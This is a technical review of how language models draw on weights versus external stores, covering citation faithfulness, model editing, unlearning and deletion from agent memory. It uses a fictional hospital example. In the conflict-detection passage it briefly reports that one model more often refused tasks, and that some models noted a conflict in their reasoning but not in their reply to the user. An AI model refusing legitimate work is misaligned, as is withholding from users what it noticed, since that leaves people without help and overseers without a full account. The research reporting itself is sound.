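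Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked what their 31 models could recall when nothing in the prompt conflicted with the memorised answer. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they seemed to follow the prompt only because they had no memorised answer to give instead. Larger models tended to rely more on their weights, but wording also had a large effect. The prompt stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A substitution test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompts worded differently, and the hospital would have to test the questions its doctors ask.

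*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is unfortunate, because changing facts are a main reason to have a store. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect among mostly stable facts, where the subject's popularity mattered instead. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick gave it up for 84.6% of the least-known subjects and 53.8% of the best-known.

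A model that detects a conflict between a document and what it learned in training could at least mention it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five models in their study usually answered correctly, and generated documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer to each. In a multiple-choice test that also used two older collections, the models mostly adopted the document's answer, except in a collection with blatantly false claims. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In more realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused.

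Developers can train models to follow the store more closely. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 questions with substituted names for this purpose. A model that always follows the store would do very well on the substitution test, but it would also repeat every error a curator makes.

### Do citations follow the source?

A citation can point to the wrong source even when the answer depends on the store. Wallat and colleagues tested this by having Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to give cited answers, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then appended a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was a random one. Wallat and colleagues interpret this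 as post-rationalisation, in which a model arrives at an answer first and then finds a passage with matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. The citation switched to the altered text for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The two teams used different models, phrases and scoring rules, so the lower rates do not show that citation has improved.

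Khan and Bhuyan also show how easily such a test can mislead. When they added words to passages that the answer already cited for another statement, the model cited those passages somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases. This high rate is not evidence that the added words caused the citations. The same prompts without those words give a rate of 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that were already cited.

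Even the lower rates could have another explanation. A model told to answer from the passages might just be following that instruction when it cites the doctored one, which does contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and have not checked the cases by hand. A changed citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's weights, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times. The experiment measures how easily a few words can redirect a citation. That is a reason to distrust citations, but it doesn't show how many answers come from the weights.

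Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The training did not detectably improve how faithfully any of the agents cited, and one did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the rewards never depended on whether a citation was faithful.

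### Looking for the source inside the network

Some researchers trace citations through the network instead of rewording prompts. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the activity of individual components from one run into the other. If copying a component's activity made the model more likely to open a citation bracket after its answer, that component played a part in citing.

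Many components influenced whether the model cited a document. An early layer seems to mark that "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question, the middle layers process this mark, and late layers determine whether the model cites. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing. The network's activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Amplifying the citing components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

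Citing and answering therefore appear to be partly separate processes. For the hospital, this suggests that a model could cite an entry just because the entry mentions the right drugs. But the evidence comes from one small model and short questions about single facts. An irrelevant document would usually name a different country as well as a different capital, so it is hard to tell whether the model was matching a name or recognising a relevant fact.

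*Attributing Response to Context* identifies attention heads and MLP layers that bring retrieved content into the answer, and alters them to change how the model uses its documents. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the conflict between a capital city stated in the prompt and the one the model remembers becomes visible only in the second half of the network. They also cite research in which heads that promoted the prompt's answer and heads that promoted the remembered one swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly. An auditor therefore can't learn where an answer came from just by watching a fixed set of heads.

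### Graph paths as explanations

A knowledge graph seems to explain an answer better than a citation does, because it can show a chain of facts. In the hospital's case, the path shows that drug A inhibits enzyme E, which breaks down drug B. *KnowPath* (2025) has a language model propose such paths from its own knowledge and uses them to explore a graph. It describes the result as an "intuitive and trustworthy reasoning process".

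Whether the path explains the answer depends on what produces the answer. If the system pastes the path into a prompt, it is one more piece of text, and the model may ignore it. But a program can also run the path as a query on the graph $G$:

$$\{x : (\text{A, inhibits}, e) \in G \text{ and } (e, \text{breaks down}, x) \in G \text{ for some } e\}.$$

The result is drug B. If a curator deletes entry 2, the result is empty, whatever a language model learned in training. Because the path completely determines the answer, removing an entry is an exact test of whether the answer depends on it.

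Many systems mix the two approaches. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of asking which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. Earlier agents follow the graph from the award to the actors to the directors, but rely on the language model to decide which directors are American. The model might include Tom Hooper, who is British. Liu and colleagues' system, CCoR, finds a second path in the graph for nationality, and a program runs both paths as one query.

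An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from queries to the graph, 0.5 if a model makes the final selection from the graph's results, and 0 if the model answers alone. On ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions that often require several steps, two earlier agents averaged 30.3% and 37.1% of the maximum with GPT-4.1-mini, and CCoR averaged 69.1%. CCoR loses points when it cannot build a working query and falls back on the model's own knowledge. It logs each fallback, so an auditor can tell which answers the graph fully determined.

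*UltRAG* (2026) is harder to classify. A neural network runs the query and gives each node a probability of being an answer, and a language model then chooses the final answer. The log can show which candidates the language model received, but not why it chose one.

A path that fully determines the answer can still be a bad reason for it. In CCoR, a language model still chooses which relations to follow and may choose the wrong ones. The entries may also be wrong. *Bounded Path Context* (2026) warns that stored paths can support an audit trail but do not guarantee the facts are correct.

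### Is a partly faithful citation still useful?

There is a good case for relying on citations. A doctor who follows a correct citation to a study can judge the evidence there, however the model arrived at its answer. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, most citations stayed the same when words were added that might have changed them. Developers can also make models more likely to rely on the store by training them to look facts up. When Feldman and colleagues analysed their web-trained model's mistakes on questions about little-known subjects, they found that it had usually retrieved the wrong fact and only rarely misused the fact it retrieved.

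However, these benefits depend on readers checking the citations, and a citation may make them less inclined to check. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people overconfident in a model's decisions. Knowing that a small share of citations are unfaithful does not help a doctor spot which ones, because they look like the others. It helps a curator even less, because a curator needs to know what caused a wrong answer in order to correct it, and will look in the wrong place if the answer cites a supporting document that played no part in it.

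How faithful a system's citations need to be therefore depends on the task. A doctor reading up on a drug can use citations as a list of places to check. For routine interaction warnings, the hospital would do better to have a program query the store and use the language model only to put the result into words. Staff could then compare each sentence with the query's result, and trace a wrong result to an incorrect entry, a missing entry or the query.

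## How reliably can a fact be changed inside the weights?

When a wrong answer comes from a store, a curator can look for the entry and correct it, but a network's weights contain no such entry. Retraining the whole network on corrected text would take far too much computation for one fact, so researchers have developed methods for model editing, which means changing the weights so that the network gives a new answer about one fact and otherwise stays the same.

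### Ways to edit a network

The simplest method is to train the model further on the new fact, usually changing only a few layers. This method long had a poor reputation because each new fact tended to overwrite others. Some methods, such as MEND and RLEdit, train a second, smaller network to modify the adjustment ordinary training would make so that it does less damage.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a module that intercepts certain inputs. GRACE, for example, keeps a codebook of hidden states. When an input produces a hidden state that matches one in the codebook, GRACE replaces that state with one that leads to the new answer. The added module grows with the number of edits, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *More Edits, More Stable* that memory use and running time grow with it.

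Locate-then-edit methods look for the layers that contribute most to recalling facts and directly change a weight matrix there. The best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. The input vector $k$ is a key, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under it.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, illustrate the procedure with the false fact that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of "Malaysia". Without changing any weights, a program first searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the network complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". It puts random text before the sentence so that $v_*$ will work in different contexts.

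The second step finds a new matrix $\hat W$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the columns of $K_0$ are keys whose values should stay the same, and $C = K_0 K_0^\top$, the solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

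$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*).$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0, the edit does not change the other fact's output, and if it is 0.3, that output shifts by 30% of the change made for Malaysia. An edit about one drug could therefore affect another drug with a similar key, and nobody can tell from the names which drugs have similar keys.

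MEMIT extends ROME by fitting thousands of new facts at once and spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a projection that removes the part of each update that would change the outputs for a set of preserved keys.

### Four standards for an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by four standards. The questions below illustrate them with an edit meant to make the model output that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The first three questions come from QAEdit, a benchmark introduced in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth is invented.

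| Standard | Test question | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edit takes | To whom was Grete Stern married? | The model answers "Horacio Coppola" |
| Generalisation: it holds under rephrasing | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | The model gives the same answer |
| Locality: unrelated facts stay | When was the clock tower built in London? | The model answers as it did before |
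| Portability: consequences follow | Where was Grete Stern's husband born? | The model gives Coppola's birthplace |

A store passes the first and third tests almost automatically, because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. The fourth test is difficult for stores too.

### Why the early scores were too high

Earlier papers reported that around 96% of edits succeeded. Yang and colleagues used six methods to correct wrong answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, applying each edit separately to the original model. When they tested the models the way researchers test ordinary question answering, about 39% of the edits worked. The same edits scored 96% under the older way of testing, so the drop came mainly from the change in testing rather than from the new questions.

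The older tests made editing look better in four ways. They used the exact question from the edit, with no surrounding instructions. They used teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks only the model's prediction for each next token. They cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, and they gave credit for partial matches.

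Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", each name is one token, and the model begins with "Albert". With teacher forcing, the program counts one error and supplies "Wilhelm" before the model continues. If the model then predicts "Conrad Röntgen", it scores two out of three, even though a user would have seen a wrong name.

Cutting off the output at the length of the right answer hid even more failures. When Llama-3-8B received a bare question, 95.4% of ROME's edits passed with this cutoff, but only 47.8% passed when the output ran to its natural end. One edited model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of the drop therefore comes from models that produce the new fact but don't stop there, which is a different fault from failing to learn it.

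A network in use would need many corrections, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same network. FT-M, a form of further training, reached an average reliability of 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 2.8%. The paper gives 9.3% for the other methods, but according to its results table, that average includes FT-M.

Even FT-M's result had a serious drawback, since its average score on unrelated questions was about 9%. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact, but only about 2% of its edits worked. In a smaller test with MEMIT, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches, and the first batch's success rate fell sharply as they added the others.

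### Thousands of edits in a row

Later work has identified some of the causes. Gupta and colleagues found that locate-then-edit methods make a network assign too high a probability to the new facts. Llama-3-8B normally gave facts it had already learned a probability of 0.49, but after editing with a batched version of ROME it gave the new facts 0.99. The values in the edited matrices also grew, and with MEMIT the overall magnitude of a matrix rose to more than ten times its original value. This growth gives the edited layers more influence on the network's output, which helps the edit succeed but overwhelms the contributions of the other layers.

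The ENCORE method stops searching for $v_*$ as soon as the new answer is the most probable one, and it penalises growth of the matrix. It made 10,000 edits, in batches of 100, without reducing the model's scores on general language tasks.

*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead edits different layers for each fact. It tests 8,000 edits made one at a time, then extends the run to 20,000. After 8,000 edits, Llama-3-8B scored 82.1% on the edited facts of ZsRE, a standard editing benchmark, up from 36.6% before editing.

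The longest runs use what Ma, Chen and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the method joins the key and the direction in which the layer's output should move into one list $z$. It keeps a running mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these lists over all edits so far, and works with

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes the part of the update that all edits share and leaves the part specific to each fact. Updates for unrelated facts then interfere less, and their size stays bounded. Small updates also keep the mean and standard deviation from drifting, so the estimates of both improve as edits accumulate. This explains why, surprisingly, later edits in a sequence worked better with the earlier edits than without them. The proof assumes that the drift fades over time, an assumption the researchers could check only indirectly.

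Their own method, StableEdit, continued to 2 million edits. In a run of about 20,000 edits to a Mistral model, it scored 78.9% on the edited facts. Without normalisation it scored 39.1%, the same as the unedited model.

None of these three studies used the realistic evaluation. Ma, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on matching tokens may be incomplete, and they leave this to future work. The scoring rule greatly affects the results. On CounterFact, another standard benchmark, an edit usually counts as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, even if the model would still give a different answer. HiEdit scored 66.5% on that measure, but 31.7% when Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. Two other recent papers, *BetaEdit* (2026) and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), also report the standard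 measures.

Fine-tuning, the oldest method, gives the best results under realistic testing. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing researchers had been training on each fact until the network learned it before moving on to the next. Their method, LocFT-BF, instead goes through the whole list many times in small batches, as ordinary training does, and changes only one well-chosen part of the network. It got at least 98.8% of 3,000 edits right in each of nine combinations of model and dataset, while AlphaEdit ranged from 2.7% to 94.3%.

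| Method | Longest run | How the edits arrive | Realistic evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 10,000 | In batches of 100 | No |
| HiEdit | 20,000 | One at a time | No |
| StableEdit | 2 million | In batches of 100 | No |
| LocFT-BF | 100,000 | As one list, with repeated passes | Yes |

In the largest test, LocFT-BF made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights. The edited model answered 99.8% of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 57.6% when they were rephrased. Its average score on general tasks fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.5%.

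The method also relies on an external store, a list of every correction made so far. To add a correction, the developer puts it on the list and trains on the whole list again. An auditor can read the list, but it records what the developer meant to change, and the rephrasing score shows how far the network can differ from it.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also found that training almost any single part of the network was enough for the edits to succeed. This weakens the case for locating a fact before editing it. The finding shows where a network can store a new answer, which may not be where it stored the old one.

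### Does the new answer replace the old one?

If a network can store a new answer anywhere in its weights, the old one may remain elsewhere. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking edited models to choose between the old and new answers. One model, edited to say that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe", gave that answer to an open question but picked its old answer, "New Gods", from a list.

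They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods. The first two columns below show success on open questions, and the third shows how often the model chose the new answer from a list.

| Method | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
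| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly taught the model to produce certain words without changing what it treats as true. The results may show only that the edits did not carry over to a new question format. Either way, checking an edit by repeating the original question will not reveal the problem.

AlphaEdit did well on this test, but its edits were easy to undo. When the prompt included a passage supporting the model's old answer, the share of new answers fell from 79% to about 6%. If the fictional hospital edits its network but leaves an outdated passage in the store, retrieving that passage may therefore bring the old answer back.

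Edits can become less reliable when the same facts change more than once. The researchers replaced the 1,000 new answers with false ones, then restored the new answers. AlphaEdit's rate on the list test was 79.4% after the first round and 56.8% after the third, although the target answers were identical. Restoring an old value in an external store returns the entry to exactly its earlier state.

### What should an edited network believe?

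Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing is badly defined. An edit should change the answers to related questions, but often nobody can say what those answers should be. Philosophers have the same difficulty with belief revision, the study of how a rational person should take in new information.

The paper lists 12 open problems, several of which concern the goal of an edit. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Similarly, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't establish where the prime minister lives now.

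The hospital would face this problem when study 1 proves fraudulent. The fraud removes the reason to believe that drug A inhibits enzyme E but doesn't show what drug A does, and ROME needs a definite new answer to insert. The hospital could insert "unknown", but the network would still need an answer about whether A interacts with B, and the two drugs might interact in another way.

The right conclusion to draw from an edited fact also depends on what other information the network stores. Reasonable people who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit is not necessarily a mistake. People also judge a claim partly by who makes it, but an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source.

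A second group of problems concerns how to test edits. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The last group concerns whether language models have beliefs to edit at all. A model may express the views of different people in different contexts, or it may be closer to a database that people maintain. It is also unclear why a little training on one question and answer should trigger whatever process a model has for revising its views.

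Hase and colleagues tested edits in a setting where the right answers were known. They generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, then trained a network on them from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. Bayes' rule gave the exact probability that each related statement should have after an edit. The edited networks' probabilities consistently differed from these, and the edits carried over poorly to related facts. These failures can't be attributed to uncertainty about the right answers. However, the setting is artificial, and an edit can be useful without matching an ideal reasoner.

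Later benchmarks test consequences that have one right answer. WikiBigEdit takes real changes from Wikidata and includes questions that combine two facts. In the Mistral run of about 20,000 edits, StableEdit raised the score on single facts from 39.1% to 78.9%, but on two-fact questions only from 29.9% to 37.2%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) distinguishes edited models that work through the intermediate fact to reach such answers from those that state the final answer first and describe the intermediate fact afterwards. These tests make one of the 12 problems measurable, but they do not help with a retraction like the hospital's. The editing methods in this section still receive a new answer without a source or evidence.

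### Removing a fact by training

Sometimes a developer wants to remove private or dangerous content and has no new answer to put in its place. Unlearning by training usually means training the finished network further with a different goal. A simple version minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the ordinary loss on the text to remove, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on text the network should still handle well, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The minus sign makes the unwanted text less probable. The formula rewards a network for not producing the text, which it can achieve without losing the information.

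Relearning tests by O'Brien and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that unlearning often fails to remove information from the weights. A little further training restored much of what unlearning had supposedly removed from fully trained models. Ghosal and colleagues also found that unlearning damaged facts that should have stayed.

To confirm that a fact has been removed, a developer needs to run a relearning test as well as ask the model questions, because a model can encode an answer that it never gives. Gekhman and colleagues showed this with probes.

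How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a company runs the model itself and doesn't let customers train it further, changing the model's output may be enough to keep ordinary users from getting the fact. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to recover it. A person who has asked a company to erase their data has a stronger complaint in either case, because the company may still hold the data in a form that a few steps of training would bring back.

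## What else must change when an entry in a store changes?

A developer can remove a fact from a model's external store by deleting its entry, whereas retraining a network to forget a fact can leave it in the weights. Deletion works well for isolated facts, but other entries, summaries and copies often depend on the deleted entry.

### Forgetting by deletion

The best evidence on deletion comes from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. In the tests described here, they tried to remove 10 authors, or 5% of the data. They also trained a comparison model on only the other 190. Ideally, after forgetting the 10 authors, the first model would behave exactly like the comparison model.

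A statistical test compares the two models' scores on the questions about the forgotten authors. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models' scores followed the same distribution. TOFU counts the forgetting as successful if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning that the test did not detect a difference. That is weaker than showing the models are the same, and with only 200 questions the test could miss a small difference. A second score measures general ability on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world.

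Zhao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to look up facts in a database, then trained it on the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, with the facts about them stored in the database. Deleting the entries for the 10 authors to be forgotten was enough to pass TOFU's unlearning test, with no further training and no loss of general ability. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM.

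Both teams compared deletion with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a strong method of unlearning by training. For an unwanted answer $y$ to a question $x$, NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the answer's probability before unlearning, $p_\theta$ its probability now, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss levels off near zero once the answer is improbable, so training stops pushing. Simply reversing the sign of the ordinary loss has no such limit and does more damage. NPO still reduced general ability, and it harmed answers about authors that the model was supposed to remember.

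TOFU is an easy case for a store. Its authors are invented, whereas a Llama model may already have facts about real people in its weights. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained every TOFU fact, and knew which entries to delete. In a real store, a person may appear under several names. When Co-LMLM finds no matching entry, it falls back on its weights, which may still hold the fact. Parts of the general-ability score also can't be compared directly between methods, because the lookup models' reference answers contain lookups. Most importantly, the benchmark does not test whether deleting a fact also removes anything inferred from it.

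### A retraction worked by hand

Suppose a journal retracts study 1 on 1 June, and a curator at the fictional hospital deletes entry 1, (drug A, inhibits, enzyme E). The store still contains entry 3, (drug A, interacts with, drug B), which a program inferred from entries 1 and 2. If entry 3 has no other support, the curator should delete it too. But if a separate clinical report describes patients who fell ill after taking both drugs, entry 3 should stay.

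Doyle (1979) designed the truth maintenance system for this kind of decision. Such a system records the justifications for each belief, where a justification is a set of other beliefs that together are enough to support it. It labels a belief IN if every member of at least one justification is IN, and otherwise OUT. If $\mathcal{J}(n)$ is the set of justifications for belief $n$, the rule is

$$\mathrm{in}(n) = \bigvee_{J \in \mathcal{J}(n)} \; \bigwedge_{a \in J} \mathrm{in}(a).$$

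The large symbols mean "or" and "and". Premises, such as the studies themselves, are IN until someone withdraws them.

| Belief | Justifications | Before the retraction | After, without the clinical report | After, with the clinical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 is sound | Premise | IN | OUT | OUT |
| Study 2 is sound | Premise | IN | IN | IN |
| Entry 1: A inhibits E | Study 1 | IN | OUT | OUT |
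| Entry 2: E breaks down B | Study 2 | IN | IN | IN |
| Entry 3: A interacts with B | Entries 1 and 2 together, or the clinical report | IN | OUT | IN |

Beliefs that support each other can remain in a store after the evidence for them is retracted. Suppose the hospital's program stores every interaction in both directions, so that "A interacts with B" and "B interacts with A" each count as a reason for the other. If the program checked them one at a time after the retraction, it would find a reason for each and keep both. Instead, it can mark everything that depended on study 1 as OUT, then restore only what it can rebuild from the remaining premises. Without the clinical report, neither statement is restored.

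De Kleer (1986) proposed a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. Entry 3 would have two sets, {study 1, study 2} and {clinical report}. When the journal retracts study 1, the system disregards every set that contains it. The hospital can also check in advance which warnings would lose all support if study 1 were retracted. But the labels can grow very long, because $n$ assumptions have $2^n$ possible combinations.

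The hospital's provenance column is not quite enough for either method, because it records how entry 3 came into the store but not everything that supports the entry now. If the clinical report arrived in April, a curator might see that the warning was already there and add nothing. In June, a program that followed the provenance would then delete the warning, even though the report was still good evidence for it.

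### Why logic does not settle what to give up

The AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), distinguishes two kinds of change. Contraction, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains, removes a belief without asserting its negation. Revision adds a new belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. If $K$ is everything a reasoner believes, including all the logical consequences, revision by $p$ amounts to contraction by "not $p$" followed by adding $p$:

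$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

Retracting study 1 calls for contraction, which a curator can do by deleting an entry. But a doctor who searches the store and finds no interaction may conclude that the drugs are safe together. The hospital would do better to show that it has withdrawn a warning and is reviewing the evidence.

AGM also requires minimal change, keeping as many of the old beliefs as possible. This does not always determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose a good trial finds that A and B do not interact. The hospital must now give up entry 3, but entry 1, entry 2 and the rule for combining them still imply it. Dropping any one of the three would remove the contradiction. A pharmacist might suspect the rule because it ignores the dose, but logic alone is not enough to make that choice. Hase and colleagues cite the advice to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power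 and informational value, but they note that no single theory of how to choose is generally accepted.

Minimal change can even conflict with truth maintenance. Once the hospital has given up entry 1, entry 3 contradicts nothing that remains, so a reasoner trying to lose as little as possible could keep it. The reasoner can tell that entry 3 has lost its support only by checking the record of justifications.

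### Copies that outlive the original

Even after the curator removes entries 1 and 3, the interaction may remain in a report that GraphRAG generated, in a search index, in a prompt saved for reuse, or in the notes of an agent that read the entry in March. A model trained on the store may also encode the interaction in its weights.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that when current memory systems forget a record, they usually change one representation of it and leave its derived copies intact. Many systems only lower an old memory's rank in searches, so the right query can still retrieve it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested how systems handle users' requests, made in ordinary conversation, to replace or delete information. A-Mem, the system of linked notes, could overwrite a note but not delete one. It handled nearly all requests to replace information but kept most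 of the information users asked it to delete.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) measured how secrets spread into an agent's memories. The researchers planted 35 secrets, such as a door code, in conversations from which a small language model wrote memories. The model copied 14 of the secrets word for word into derived memories. After an ordinary deletion, an attacker who held all the files and current encryption keys could recover all 35. When each memory had its own key, the attacker could still recover 22.

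The paper computes each derived memory's key from the keys of its sources. Destroying a source's key then makes everything derived from it unreadable, and the attacker recovered none of the secrets. But this can also destroy a lot of useful memory. If a summary draws on 137 turns of conversation, its chance of surviving the deletion of a random 1% of turns is $0.99^{137}$, or about 25%. The paper estimates that for a typical writer that also reads earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of the turns erases 74.8% of the derived memories.

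Such broad erasure suits a request for privacy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion in a conversation as removing the content and every message derived from it. This would go too far for the hospital's retraction, because the warning about A and B should remain if the clinical report supports it. Anyone deleting an entry from a store therefore needs to specify the reason.

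*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method better suited to corrections. The system first withdraws everything derived from the faulty source so that no agent uses it. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and republishes only the items that pass a check. In tests on two collections of agent tasks, systems without such repair left 69.8% to 94.3% of invalidated memories available to agents. MEMOREPAIR reduced this to zero, but only with a complete record of which memories had influenced which others. It recovered over 90% of the replacements that could pass the check, with 57% to 76% of the work needed to repair everything.

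Graph stores built from documents have a related problem. When LightRAG adds a document, it merges the new graph into the existing one. According to *Lightfoot* (2026), the result depends on what the system indexed earlier and in what order, so removing a source is approximate at best. Lightfoot instead computes every derived record only from data extracted from passages still in the store. When it deletes a document, it recomputes the records that document affected, which produces the same store as indexing the remaining documents from scratch. *post-graph-rag* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard for reports on groups of linked entities. It replaces all the old reports when it rebuilds them, and warns the user if the oldest report predates the latest change to the graph.

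### Entries with dates

Some stores keep old entries and record when they applied. *ECHO* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each statement two time intervals: valid time, when the statement is true in the world, and known time, when the system had it on record. If a patient took both drugs in April, an investigator could look up what the hospital's store showed then, before the journal retracted study 1, and what it shows about April now.

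For a question about subject and relation $k$, ECHO looks for the statements whose two intervals contain the requested times $t_v$ and $t_k$:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,s : s \text{ is about } k,\; t_v \in \mathrm{valid}(s),\; t_k \in \mathrm{known}(s)\,\}.$$

The system can answer if there is one supported statement, and it reports missing evidence if there are none. If several statements disagree, it does not choose one just because it is most similar to the question. A search index can suggest statements, but the system uses a separate ledger to determine which are current, so an outdated index should not bring a withdrawn warning back into use.

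The index may still contain the withdrawn text, however. Qian and colleagues write that a deletion must carry through to derived indexes and to the cached packets of evidence that the system prepares for the model, but they do not measure whether it does. They test individual components, retrieval and the accuracy of answers. The accuracy results are mixed. In the August version, ECHO answered 38 of 91 questions correctly and Mem0 answered 59, while in a later comparison on different terms, ECHO led by 56.3% to 51.7%.

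Dates also do not show what depends on what. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* with simulated agents that publish items such as software libraries. An agent checks that a library is safe and remembers the result. Many sessions later, a user mentions that someone has revoked a security key. The library relied on that key and would now fail the check, but the user does not mention the library. The old record was true when the agent wrote it, and nothing in the store contradicts it.

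The researchers' own system, Tether, records which items each result depends on. When the agent reads a result, a program follows these links through the whole store and marks the result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed. The table shows how often agents published items that had become unsafe because of something they depended on. Each agent had instructions to reuse results established in its memory.

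| Memory | Unsafe items published | Checks per item, over all items |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Graphiti, the time-stamped graph, did fairly well mainly because the agent kept rechecking. Its records were often out of date even for the item that had failed. Of 240 revocations, 56 produced no fact about the failed item, and Graphiti invalidated only 90 of 184 earlier facts stating that a failed item was safe. In a separate test where the agents had to rely on their memories, the agent using Graphiti published 26% of the unsafe items and the agent using Tether published 12%.

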